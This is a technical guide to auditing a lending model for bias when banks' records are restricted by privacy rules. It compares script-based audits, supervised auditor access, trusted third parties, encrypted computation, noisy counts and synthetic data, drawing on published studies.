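Some companies argue that privacy law makes bias audits impossible. Comparing groups requires sensitive data, but privacy law requires companies to collect only what they need and delete it afterwards. A lender does not need an applicant's race to decide on a loan, so it does not collect that information, and nobody can test for racial bias. In an IAPP article, AI auditors report that their clients' lawyers and data scientists were often at a standstill over this. The auditors cite California's privacy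 law, which strictly limits data collection and requires companies to delete sensitive data they no longer use.

The auditors reply that companies interpret the duty to minimise data too strictly. They argue that fairness and accountability are privacy principles too, and that a company allowed to use data to make decisions should also be allowed to use the data it needs to check that those decisions are fair. Some of their clients had kept so little data that they could not tell whether their models were accurate, let alone biased. Other clients asked selected customers for the information and explained what it was for. The auditors sell this kind of work, so they have an interest in the conclusion, and they do not count how many companies interpret the law too strictly.

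The text of the GDPR partly supports them. It treats statistical analysis as compatible with the original purpose of collecting data, provided there are safeguards, and it does not cover anonymous counts. But the argument that the law blocks access is stronger for data on ethnicity. In the EU regulation, legislators explained that they needed to extend the legal basis for bias detection because deployers and other kinds of AI could also cause harmful bias. Before July 2026, a bank in the EU had a much weaker legal basis for testing for ethnic bias without asking for consent.

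A company that cites privacy law when it refuses to share counts by sex or age is probably reading the law too broadly, but it may well be right to withhold individual records on ethnicity.

### What an audit agreement should contain

Once the firm knows which rule applies, it can put the permission in writing. The examples below are for an audit by sex and age, which avoids the rules on special categories of data.

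| Clause | What it should settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Who wants the audit, why, and which uses are off limits | The bank instructs the firm to help measure differences in approvals and errors by sex and age. Nobody may use the data for marketing or decisions about individuals. |
| Fields | The variables, the period and the people covered | Score, decision, repayment status, sex and age band for all applications from January to June 2026. No names or addresses. |
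| Place of analysis | Whose computers and staff do the work | A bank employee runs the firm's script on the bank's computers. |
| Outputs | What may leave the bank, the smallest permitted group and who checks it | Counts of applicants, approvals and repayments for each group. The bank withholds counts below 10. |
| Deletion | What each side deletes and keeps, and by when | The bank deletes the working file 30 days after both sides accept the results. The firm keeps the counts and the script. |
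| Publication | Who may see the results and who can object | The firm may share the results with other clients without naming the bank. The bank has 14 days to remove confidential details. |

If the audit covers ethnicity under the EU exception, the agreement should also record why other data would not be enough and who at the bank has access. Keeping the records at the bank makes the other conditions easier to meet, and there are several technical ways to keep them there.

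The clause on outputs needs care, because readers can sometimes work out a withheld count by subtraction. If the bank reports 400 applicants in total and the counts for all groups but one add up to 393, the remaining group has seven. The bank can merge that group with another or withhold a second count, but either choice makes the audit less informative about small groups.

Publication is likely to be the hardest clause to negotiate. If the bank can veto publication, it can suppress unfavourable results, and other banks that use the same model will not learn of the problem. But the bank may refuse the audit if the right to publish is unlimited. In the US, a lender can also lose the legal protection for its self-test results if it voluntarily makes them public. A reasonable compromise is to let the bank remove its name and trade secrets from the published results, but not the disparities,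 and to let the firm use the findings to correct its model for every client.

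## Running the audit where the records are kept

If a bank cannot release its records, the loan-scoring firm can have the audit run at the bank. The four main ways to do this differ in who does the calculation and whom the firm has to trust.

| Arrangement | Who sees individual records | What the firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| The bank runs the firm's audit code | Only the bank | Counts for each group |
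| An outside auditor works inside the bank's systems | The bank and the auditor | The auditor's report |
| A trusted third party holds the protected attributes | The bank sees applications and decisions. The third party sees protected attributes and decisions, under code numbers. | Counts for each group |
| Several organisations compute on encrypted data | Each sees only its own records | Totals or disparity measures |

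### Sending code to the data holder

The cheapest option is for the firm to write a short script that a bank employee runs on the bank's computers. The script reads the agreed fields, counts applicants, approvals and repayments in each group, and saves the counts in a small file, which the employee checks and sends to the firm. Writing the script probably takes a programmer a few days. The bank's security staff will want to review the code, because a script that can read the records could also copy them. The review will be faster if the script is short and in a language the bank already uses.

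The main technical problem is that the firm cannot look at the data it is analysing. One bank may leave a missing income blank, while another enters 999999. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) found in *ZK-SR117* that a placeholder code had distorted the gap in approval rates they measured in real US mortgage applications. They could trace the error because they had the rows, but the firm would see only a plausible wrong number. The script should therefore also report the number of rows, the share of missing values in each column, how often each group code occurs and how many values are outside a sensible range. The firm can first test the script on made-up records in the bank's format.

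Published examples of a data holder running a test for outsiders are rare. One involves pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by how they play online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested whether its models would reject some people for every job. They picked 1,000 past applicants at random and asked the company to score them with 495 models. They got results for 939 people, each recommended by at least 52 models, so no one in that group was rejected by all of them. Results for the other 61 were missing because the company had changed its infrastructure over the years. The firm could face a similar problem if a bank has replaced the version of the model that the firm wants to test.

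The firm also has to trust the person who runs the script. An employee could drop some records, or run the script on several periods and send only the best result.

### Supervised access for an outside auditor

An auditor who works inside the data holder's systems can investigate odd results and change the tests along the way. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes one such audit, which researchers from Northeastern University carried out in 2020 at pymetrics, then a startup.

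To build a model, pymetrics had an employer's best staff play its games, then trained the model to pick out applicants who played like them. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race. It promised to release only models that met the four-fifths rule on this group. The auditors examined pymetrics' software and the actions of its staff to check whether the company kept this promise.

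Under Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, pymetrics paid the university $104,465 for about four months of work. The contract and the auditors' working methods included several safeguards:

- The auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings, so the company could not make payment depend on a good result.
- The university had full editorial control over the final report. The company had 30 days before any publication to start fixing problems and ask for the removal of confidential information, but it could not edit the findings.
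- The auditors did not tell the company which tests they planned.
- They published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report on a page called *Algorithm Audits*.

Other terms protected the company. The lead auditor agreed not to work for a competitor, and the team had to delete the data within 24 hours of the project's end. The auditors worked only inside a virtual machine, an online computer that pymetrics set up and paid for. There they could see the source code, the model-building files from seven client projects and, with names removed, the full data from one of those projects. They later watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the company used the code they had examined.

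| What the auditors asked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups? | Yes. |
| Do the models use demographic data as an input? | No. The training data also had no obvious proxies, such as postcodes. |
| Can a client get a biased model past the tests by supplying manipulated training data? | The auditors tried and failed. |
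| Can an employee release a biased model by mistake or on purpose? | The software would allow it, but a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer make it unlikely. |
| Does the way the company fills in missing data distort the tests? | Some groups had more missing data than others, but other ways of filling the gaps made little difference to the result. |

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. But they had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to test combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or how the company rechecked its models after release.

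Critics objected to how pymetrics presented the audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, classes it as a second-party audit, meaning one done by contractors, and reserves "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the company. Many researchers signed an open letter criticising pymetrics for marketing a "third-party audit" that it had funded and its employees had co-authored. The auditors wrote the final report alone, but four employees co-authored the published paper. The safeguards are a good answer to the suspicion that pymetrics bought a favourable result, but not to the concern that it helped choose the questions.

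Later evidence shows that the scope mattered. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's recommendations on about 4.2 million real applications from 2018 to 2022, and the company had no power to edit or veto their research. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers analysed each position separately, about 11% of the positions with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

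This does not contradict the audit, which covered pre-release tests on the bias group. The auditors had warned that they could not directly check whether that group resembled the people who would apply. The lesson for the loan-scoring firm is to include real decisions in an audit and to analyse each bank separately.

A firm of 12 people may be unable to afford an audit at this price. Some audits under New York City's hiring law are lighter. The auditor of HackerRank's plagiarism detector read documents, interviewed staff, observed some of the analysis and inspected samples of the company's own bias-testing data. This takes less work than running new tests, but the auditor relies more on the company's calculations. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) describes another audit of pymetrics, prompted by the same law.

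### A trusted third party

Neither arrangement helps if the bank has never recorded the protected attribute. Veale and Binns proposed in 2017 that an independent third party could hold these data for companies. For example, the bank could give each applicant a code number. After deciding on the loan, it could direct them to the third party's website, where they could state their ethnicity. The bank would send its decisions under the same code numbers, and the third party would match them to the ethnicities and return counts of decisions for each group. The bank would not learn anyone's ethnicity, and the third party would not need names.

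*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska et al., 2026) argues that this also makes consent more credible, because job applicants can refuse an independent organisation more freely than an employer. In the paper's design, the employer cannot see who answered, because the system creates a dummy entry for everyone who declined.

Some large companies already use outside organisations in a similar way. According to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), Airbnb does so to measure whether bookings are accepted at different rates for different racial groups, and Meta does so to measure how fairly it shows advertisements. Both companies rely on estimates of race.

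A small firm could hardly pay for such an organisation alone, but a university or trade association could serve many lenders at once. He and colleagues suggest research centres and non-profit organisations, but do not say who should qualify or who should supervise them. A single security breach could expose the protected attributes of every lender's applicants. The counts can also be misleading if rejected applicants decline to answer more often than approved ones, a problem that also arises when the bank itself asks.

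### Adding up figures without revealing them

Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Additive secret sharing is one of the simplest methods. Suppose three banks use the firm's model and have approved 120, 45 and 35 applicants from group B. The firm wants the total, but no bank wants to reveal its own figure.

1. The banks agree to use only the numbers from 0 to 999 and to drop the thousands from any sum, so 1,120 becomes 120.
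2. Each bank splits its figure into three shares. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its figure.
3. Each bank keeps one share and sends one to each of the other banks.
4. Each bank adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the result.
5. Anyone can add the three announced numbers to get the total.

| | Share for bank 1 | Share for bank 2 | Share for bank 3 | Sum |
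|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 splits 120 | 417 | 268 | 435 | 1,120 → 120 |
| Bank 2 splits 45 | 902 | 371 | 772 | 2,045 → 45 |
| Bank 3 splits 35 | 156 | 640 | 239 | 1,035 → 35 |
| Announced | 1,475 → 475 | 1,279 → 279 | 1,446 → 446 | 1,200 → 200 |

Bank 2 receives the share 268 from bank 1 but can't work out bank 1's figure from it, because a random share could have come from any figure. From the final total, bank 2 can work out that the other two banks approved 155 people between them, but not how many each approved. If the banks repeat the procedure for the number of applicants in group B and the numbers of applicants and approvals in group A, the firm can calculate the disparate impact ratio.

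If two of the three banks share their figures with each other, they can subtract both figures from the total and learn the third bank's. With only two banks, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's, so the method would hide nothing from them.

The total can also hide a disparity at one bank. Suppose three banks each approve 60% of group A, and together they approve 200 of 400 applicants from group B, or 50%. The combined ratio is 0.83. But if bank 2 approves only 45 of its 150 applicants from group B, or 30%, its own ratio is 0.5. More complex protocols can compare each bank's ratio with 0.8 in encrypted form and reveal only how many banks fall below that threshold.

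### Encrypted audits in practice

In an early demonstration, *Blind Justice* (2018), Kilbertus and colleagues split people's protected attributes between a company and a regulator. The two could then train a fairer model, or check an existing one, without either seeing anyone's attributes. Encrypted computation has since been used for real measurements. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses it to measure pay gaps by sex and race without seeing participants' private data, according to He and colleagues.

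He and colleagues also tested their own design with the job site InfoJobs. The employer and the third party each hold one share of every protected attribute, and together they calculate the disparities. The system processed 1.78 million applications in about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines. Building it took a data scientist about five months, with help from colleagues, and most of the effort went into preparing data and designing a dashboard.

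The trial shows that the calculation is fast enough for regular use, but not that two independent organisations would manage to work together, because InfoJobs acted as the third party itself. The trial also used only age and gender, which candidates had already given to the site. The design assumes that both sides follow the protocol and do not combine their shares.

LinkedIn uses encrypted computation in production, according to Osoba and colleagues. One team has estimates of each member's race, and the product team has the results of the AI system under test. Both teams encrypt the members' identities so that they can match records without revealing names. The product team also encrypts its results so that the other team can add them up for each racial group without reading them. Only the totals are decrypted. The company has measured two ranking systems this way and found no statistically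 significant racial disparities.

Osoba and colleagues found testing the software harder than designing the encryption. Testing cost at least ten times as much as it would for a comparable system with only one party, partly because many bugs appeared only when the two sides interacted. Both sides were teams in the same company, which makes coordination easier than it would be between a small firm and a bank.

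He and colleagues have published their code, but a small firm would probably still need months of skilled work to use it. This makes sense only if the banks refuse to share even their counts, because with those a simple script gives the same answer at far lower cost.

### Proving a result without showing the model

A company can prove to outsiders that its model passed a test without showing them the model or the records. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement while revealing nothing else. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to a specific model and set of records without revealing them. It then produces a proof, which anyone can check, that this model has the stated disparity on those records.

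Uddin and colleagues did this for a model of US mortgage decisions. They split 32,768 applications into 32 batches and proved the gap in approval rates for each batch in under four seconds. The combined result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap in the full test data. However, they tested only one type of model, and their software could not yet handle gradient-boosted trees, which are common in credit scoring.

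Proofs are also becoming practical for larger models. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) produced one for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. They estimate that an earlier method would need 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a model with only 62,000 parameters. Their method is fast because it calculates a limit on how large the disparity could be from the model's parameters and summary statistics about the population, without running the model on individual people. A lender would still have to measure the disparity among its actual applicants.

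A proof based on a fixed set of records does not guarantee the same result for people outside that set. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends testing on fresh data independent of the model and its training data.

Secure hardware is probably more realistic for a small firm. Some processors have a sealed area that keeps data hidden while a program runs and then certifies which program ran. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft offer this. Uddin and colleagues note that it runs at nearly normal speed and is simpler to set up than a cryptographic proof. But users have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have found serious security flaws in such hardware.

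### Whether the records are genuine and complete

Encryption hides the records and a proof shows the calculation was correct, but neither shows that the bank supplied the right records. Suppose a bank leaves out 50 rejected applicants from group B. In the original example, group B's approval rate would rise from 50% to 57%, and the disparate impact ratio from 0.83 to 0.95. Every cryptographic check would still succeed. Encryption can also make the omission harder to notice, because nobody outside the bank can see the records.

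A commitment stops the bank from changing its records later, but not from choosing favourable ones at the start. Uddin and colleagues propose that the bank commit to its whole dataset before a random number it cannot control determines the sample. They did not fully build this safeguard, and it would not show that the dataset was complete. Direct access does not fully solve the problem either. The pymetrics auditors could read the code and data but had to assume that the company had given them representative material.

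Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. In one of LinkedIn's measurements, every racial group scored below 80% of the average for the full test data, which would be impossible if the groups together included everyone in that data. Osoba and colleagues think this probably happened because they had to exclude members outside the US and in certain states.

The loan-scoring firm can run some checks itself. If it charges the bank for each application, it can compare the number of applicants in the audit with its invoices. It can also ask for monthly totals and look for gaps. For US mortgages, it may be able to compare the bank's counts by race and sex with the lending data that the government publishes. These checks can reveal missing applicants, but they may not catch a wrongly recorded decision or protected attribute. To catch those errors, the bank's internal auditors or a regulator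 would have to compare a random sample of rows with the original applications.

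## How much data can be withheld before an audit misleads

A bank that refuses to run the firm's script or let an auditor into its systems may still offer a reduced version of its records. It could send a random sample of applicants or remove columns it considers sensitive. It could also publish summary tables with random noise in the counts, or generate a synthetic copy of artificial records that resemble the real ones. Each option gives applicants some privacy but can also change the disparity that the firm measures.

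### A test of five kinds of data loss

Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits on two public US datasets to find out how much data loss an audit can tolerate. One dataset covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and their model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicts who has public health insurance. The audits compared Black with white people in the parole data, and Black or Native American people with white people in the insurance data.

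The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records and kept the other 30% as audit data, about 7,750 people for one model and 66,500 for the other. They repeated this for 100 random splits. Because both models had fairly small racial disparities, the researchers also created versions with a large disparity by changing people's recorded race until 95% of those with a positive prediction belonged to the disadvantaged group.

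The simulated auditors had one of three levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Losses tested |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only | Decisions and true outcomes, counted for each group | Smaller sample, added noise |
| Records with decisions | Individual records, and either the model's decisions or a way to query the model | Smaller sample, missing columns, missing values, synthetic copy |
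| Records without decisions | Individual records and the model's type and settings, from which the auditor trains a replica | Smaller sample, missing columns, missing values, synthetic copy |

Zaccour and colleagues calculated each disparity on the full audit data with a 95% confidence interval, then counted how many estimates from the reduced data fell inside that interval. They also checked whether an auditor would draw the wrong conclusion by missing a real disparity, reporting one that does not exist, or naming the wrong group as disadvantaged.

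An estimate can fall outside the interval without leading to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the bank's full records show a statistical parity difference of −0.10, with an interval from −0.12 to −0.08. Estimates of −0.14 and −0.01 both fall outside the interval, but the first still correctly shows that group B is worse off, while the second would wrongly suggest that there is almost no disparity.

The next table gives the share of estimates inside the interval, averaged over both datasets, both levels of disparity and three measures. The figures for individual records apply when the auditor has the model's decisions or can query the model.

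| What the auditor received | Estimates inside the interval |
|---|---|
| A random 30% of the records | 68% |
| A random 3% of the records | 22% |
| All records, without the least important of 18 columns | 60% |
| All records, without the six least important columns | 26% |
| All records, with 1% of the disadvantaged group's values missing from five key columns | 72% |
| The same, with 5% missing | 37% |
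| Counts from all records, with noise at epsilon 0.1 | 95% |
| Counts from 1,000 people, with noise at epsilon 0.1 | 18% |
| A synthetic copy | 4% to 9%, depending on the generator |

### Smaller samples

Random sampling does not bias the estimate but makes it less certain, which matters most when the disparity is small. In the parole data, the true statistical parity difference was −0.07, to the disadvantage of Black people. Over 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, gave a difference with the opposite sign, which would have led an auditor to conclude that the model disadvantaged white people.

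These error rates seem high. By a standard calculation, a simple random sample of 1,000 people from these two groups should show the disparity in the wrong direction only about 1% of the time. The remaining errors probably come from the method, since Zaccour and colleagues also resampled each sample and trained a new model for every split. Even so, small samples rarely hid a large disparity, although estimates of its size were often wrong.

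The number of applicants the firm needs depends on the size of the disparity and the size of the smallest group. The firm also needs to know how the bank chose the applicants. If the bank sends only the 1,000 most recent, or only those with complete files, the result may not apply to the other applicants.

An auditor who has to train a replica of the model needs far more data, because most of the records go into training. In the parole case, the auditor would have needed about 160% more records than the full audit dataset contained for at least 90% of estimates to fall inside the interval. The loan-scoring firm doesn't need a replica because it has its own model.

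### Missing columns and values

Removing columns does not distort the measured disparity if the firm first runs the model on the complete records and attaches the decisions. Distortion occurs when the firm runs the model on records that lack some of the columns the model needs. Estimates became unreliable after Zaccour and colleagues removed the five to seven least important columns from the parole data, but only two or three from the insurance data. The insurance model relied on more columns, so fewer could be removed safely.

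In the versions with a large disparity, missing columns pushed the estimate towards zero. For example, a bank might remove postcodes because they help to identify people. If the model disadvantages group B mainly through postcodes, an audit without them would miss most of the disparity. The bank might not notice, especially if it licenses the model and does not know every column the model uses.

Values that are missing more often in one group can mislead an audit in a subtler way. Zaccour and colleagues deleted values only from the disadvantaged group, in the five columns that mattered most to the model. This created an apparent disparity where the groups had been treated about equally, and made a large disparity look slightly smaller. The firm can check for this by asking for the share of missing values in each column for each group.

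### Adding noise to counts

Counts can reveal personal information even without names. Suppose a bank publishes the number of approvals for group B on Monday and again on Tuesday, after adding one applicant. If the count rises by one, anyone who knows who was added learns that the bank approved that person.

Differential privacy adds random noise to published results to limit what they reveal about any one person. The data holder chooses a number called epsilon, and adding or removing one person's record can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^epsilon, which is about 1.65 when epsilon is 0.5. A smaller epsilon means more noise and more privacy.

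For counts, data holders often draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, in which small errors are more likely than large ones. The amount of noise depends on how much one person can change the result, which for a count is at most 1. The chance that the noise exceeds some number t, in either direction, is then e^(−epsilon × t). To find the limit that the noise exceeds only 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

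t = ln(20) / epsilon = 3.0 / 0.5 ≈ 6

With an epsilon of 0.5, the published count is therefore within about 6 of the true count in 95% of releases. The noise is the same for every group, so it matters much more in small groups. In this example, the bank approves half of group B, and the firm knows how many people applied.

| Applicants in group B | Approved | Published count in 95% of releases | Approval rate the firm would calculate | Error |
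|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 194 to 206 | 48.5% to 51.5% | up to 1.5 percentage points |
| 40 | 20 | 14 to 26 | 35% to 65% | up to 15 percentage points |

If the bank approves 60% of group A, the true disparate impact ratio is 0.83 in both rows. With 400 applicants, noise in group B's count would leave the measured ratio between 0.81 and 0.86. With 40, the measured ratio could be anywhere from 0.58 to 1.08, a range too wide to be useful. This error adds to the ordinary uncertainty of a small sample.

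*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) describes a milder version of the same problem, in which the approval rate for a group of 100 is ten times as noisy as the rate for a group of 10,000. In its formula, noise shrinks with the square root of the group's size, which fits methods that add noise to each record. If the bank adds noise only to the final count, the small group's rate is 100 times as noisy as the large group's, although both errors are usually much smaller than with noise in each record.

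Adding noise to every record is a poor choice for a small audit. The classic method is randomised response. With an epsilon of 0.5, the bank would keep each applicant's true decision with a probability of 62% and otherwise reverse it. The firm knows this probability, so it could correct for the reversals on average. But in a group of 400, the corrected approval rate would be within only 19 percentage points of the true rate in 95% of releases, compared with 1.5 points for a noisy count.

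The firm should also ask for as few tables as possible, because the epsilons of overlapping tables add up. If the bank wants a total epsilon of 0.5 and publishes ten tables about the same applicants, each table gets only 0.05, and the likely error in each count rises from 6 to 60. The epsilons of cells within one table do not add up, since each applicant appears in only one cell.

In the simulations, audits using noisy tables were mostly reliable. With the full audit data, results became unreliable only when epsilon was below about 0.05, and Zaccour and colleagues consider values that low unlikely in practice. With data on 1,000 people, epsilon had to be about 0.5 or more for the results to be reliable.

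At that setting, only 8% to 63% of estimates fell inside the interval, depending on the dataset and the size of the disparity. These figures are low largely because the sample was small, while the interval was calculated from as many as 66,500 people and was very narrow. Zaccour and colleagues judged wrong conclusions highly unlikely, but this can hold only for larger disparities. Even without noise, results from their samples of 1,000 sometimes indicated the wrong group, and adding noise cannot correct that error.

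### Synthetic copies

To make a synthetic copy, the bank fits a generator, a statistical model of how the columns relate to one another, to its complete confidential dataset. It then draws artificial records from the generator. (Joined synthetic data, which Ramineni and colleagues build from two separate datasets, raise different problems.) The copy has the same format as the real data, so the firm can analyse it with its usual software and examine any group.

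Synthetic copies did worst in the simulations. Zaccour and colleagues fitted four generators to real audit records and drew 100 copies from each. Their main results table covers three of the generators: CTGAN and Copula GAN, which use neural networks, and PrivBayes, which adds noise for differential privacy. At most 8% of the estimates fell inside the interval, and almost none did in the versions with a large disparity.

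The errors were often sizable, and wherever the real data showed a disparity, the synthetic copies understated it. Data from PrivBayes showed roughly equal treatment whether the true disparity was small or large. An auditor using these copies could easily conclude that a biased model was fair. A larger copy would not help, because the generator causes the errors and they all go in the same direction.

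The full results contain some exceptions, mainly for the equal opportunity difference in the original parole data, where 84% of PrivBayes estimates fell inside the interval, as did 73% of those from the fourth generator, a simpler statistical method called a Gaussian copula. PrivBayes was probably accurate by coincidence, because a generator whose data always show equal treatment will give the right answer when the true difference is near zero.

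Zaccour and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness evaluations. Their evidence is strong for the generators they tested, but none of these used information about which relationships the audit depended on, and the large disparities were artificial. A generator designed for the audit might do better.

### Why generators lose minority patterns

A disparity is a relationship between columns, and a generator can reproduce each column accurately without preserving that relationship. In the original loan example, the bank approves 560 of 1,000 applicants, 60% of group A and 50% of group B. Suppose a generator reproduces the size of each group and the overall approval rate, but draws group and approval independently. In its copy, the bank approves about 56% of both groups, and the disparity disappears. If a generator captures only part of the relationship,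 its copy will show only part of the disparity.

Small groups suffer most. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, identify three main causes:

- The generator may be too simple for one group's patterns. Some generators link each column directly to only one other. If savings affect approval in group B but not in group A, the generator has to connect group, savings and approval at once, which this design cannot do.
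- A small group provides fewer records from which to estimate anything, and the generator may choose a structure that suits only the majority.
- Noise added for privacy is larger relative to a small group's counts.

They tested these causes on artificial data with two groups. When one group made up only 10% of the records, its part of the copy was less accurate with every generator they compared. Giving that group more complex patterns as well widened the gap for some generators.

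They then made synthetic copies of US census survey records on about 490,000 people, with roughly ten white people for every Black person. To measure accuracy, they compared the real and synthetic tables for every pair of columns. The figures below are for AIM, which was generally the most accurate generator in the study. They show the average percentage of people who would have to move to another cell to make the two tables match, so lower is better.

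| How they fitted the generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator for everyone, no noise | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| One generator for everyone, epsilon 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| A separate generator for each group, no noise | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| A separate generator for each group, epsilon 1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

The copies were about three times less accurate for Black people even without privacy noise, so the noise cannot be the main cause of the gap. Andrey and colleagues wrote the noise-free version themselves, which may be why it did worse than the noisy one. Fitting a separate generator to each group removed most of the gap, but nearly all of this benefit disappeared at an epsilon of 1. A bank may therefore be unable to get both strong privacy and an accurate copy of a small group's data.

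The study did not measure how these errors affect a bias audit. But a disparity is a difference between two groups, so an accurate copy of group A's records is little help in measuring it if the records for group B are wrong.

### Checking a copy against the real records

The firm cannot tell by looking at a synthetic copy whether it has kept the difference between groups, even if the incomes are plausible and the totals sensible. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) point out that with common generators, neither the data holder nor the user generally knows which properties of the real data have survived.

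Someone therefore has to compare the copy with real data, preferably data the generator has never seen. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) shows why unseen data matters for generators that create new examples of a rare class by blending existing ones. A common check is whether the real record nearest to each artificial one belongs to the same class. But the nearest record is often one of those the generator blended, so the artificial record passes automatically. The paper proposes splitting the real data in half, fitting the generator to one half, and checking its output against the other.

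Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *AuditLock*, describe a fuller procedure for organisations that want to release a copy:

1. The data holder sets some real records aside. Before opening them, it writes down what the copy is for, which analyses it must support and how much error is acceptable.
2. It trains one model on the copy and another on real data, then tests both on the reserved records. The copy passes if the two models' errors are close enough, after allowing for chance.
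3. It repeats the test with a deliberately bad copy, in which every column is drawn independently. If this copy is not clearly worse than the limit allows, the test is too lenient to be informative.

In Opoku and Banahene's first round of tests, on census survey data from two states and a physics dataset, neural network generators passed only 1 of 18 attempts. In a second round with two more states, none of the neural networks' 12 copies passed. The simpler Gaussian copula passed every time, but in the second round only because Opoku and Banahene had rounded up the acceptable error. The neural networks had only 4,000 training records and used default settings, and they did better in another test with 16,000 records.

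In two earlier cases, on bank marketing and diabetes, the deliberately bad copy passed, so Opoku and Banahene excluded the results. A bank that set a generous limit and didn't test a deliberately bad copy could approve a worthless one.

These tests compared prediction errors, so a copy that passed could still misstate a disparity. To check a copy for a bias audit, the bank would have to calculate the disparity on both the copy and the real records. Kulynych and colleagues describe a basic weakness of synthetic copies. If the bank knows in advance which result the firm needs and can calculate it on the real data, it could send that result instead of a copy.

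A copy is more useful when the firm does not yet know what it wants to ask. The firm can explore the copy, write its script, and then have the bank run the script on the real records. The US Census Bureau has offered researchers a service like this for one of its surveys, with staff checking the output before release.

Even then, the bank should limit the number of questions. Opoku and Banahene simulated an analyst who knew which records were in a confidential file but not their yes-or-no labels, and who could ask only for averages. When the answers were exact, the analyst could recover every label with about 60% as many questions as there were records, which would be 240 questions for 400 applicants. Rounding the answers slightly did not prevent this, but adding enough noise to them did.

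The same principle applies to a synthetic copy of the data. Kulynych and colleagues explain that if a release answers too many questions accurately, someone can reconstruct the confidential records from it, even if every published record is artificial. No copy can therefore guarantee both strong privacy and correct answers to every question the firm might ask.

### When a synthetic copy can work

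The best argument for synthetic copies is that auditing with real data from other people may be worse. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, consider an auditor who can query a model but has no data from the people it is used on. They trained a model to predict high incomes in California, where the difference between men and women in positive predictions was only 0.01. When they audited it with real data from each of the other states, the measured difference was wrong by about 0.13 on average. With data from any one of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, the auditor would have wrongly concluded that the model exceeded a limit of 0.2.

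Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the data holder design the synthetic copy around the audit. The auditor names the protected attribute and the number of records it wants. The data holder runs the model on its real records and adds the decisions as a new column. It then fits a generator that must preserve the joint table of group, true outcome and decision, with noise added for differential privacy. All four disparity measures depend only on this table, so with enough records the copy should give the right answers on average. The researchers report that the method worked on two datasets.

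This answers much of the criticism from Zaccour and colleagues, whose generators were not given the important relationships in advance. But the joint table for two groups has only eight cells, so the bank could publish those counts with the same noise. The firm would then get the same measures without the extra error a generator can add. The copy's other columns might help the firm explore why a disparity exists, but the method does not guarantee that they are accurate.

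A study of medical images is more favourable. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, generated artificial chest scans to test how well models detected COVID-19 in different age and sex groups. They treated the results on 71,037 real images as the truth, and compared estimates of those results from a large synthetic set and a small real set of 16,761 images.

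| Images of the group in the small real set | Average error with synthetic images | Average error with the small real set |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

The errors are measured in the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy that runs from −1 to 1. The synthetic images gave smaller errors than the small real set for small groups and larger errors for large groups. They also gave the correct ranking of the seven groups that could be compared, which the small real set did not.

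However, the comparison favoured the generator. Both real sets came from a pool of images, over 70% of which had also been used to train the generator. It had therefore learned from far more images than the small set contained, including many of those used to establish the true result. A bank with complete records could train its generator this way, but a small lender with only a few hundred applicants has no larger dataset to use. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested only one generator on one dataset.

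A synthetic copy is therefore defensible as audit data only under fairly narrow conditions. The bank has to run the model on the real records before it makes the copy, and the generator has to preserve the relationship between group, outcome and decision for every group in the audit. The bank should then confirm that the disparities in the copy match those in the real records, and disclose the generator, the epsilon and the number of real records in each group.

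### What to ask the data holder for

*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) recommends combining public statistics, tools for remote analysis, and secure access to complete real records. A small firm will rarely get all three, but it can request them in that order, moving to the next only when the bank refuses.

| Order | What to ask for | Conditions | What the firm can do with it |
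|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of the full records inside the bank, by script or by a supervised auditor | The bank reports missing values for each group | Measure disparities and, with supervised access, look for causes |
| 2 | Noisy counts of decisions and outcomes from all records | The bank states the epsilon and publishes only the tables the audit needs | Measure disparities between groups of at least several hundred people |
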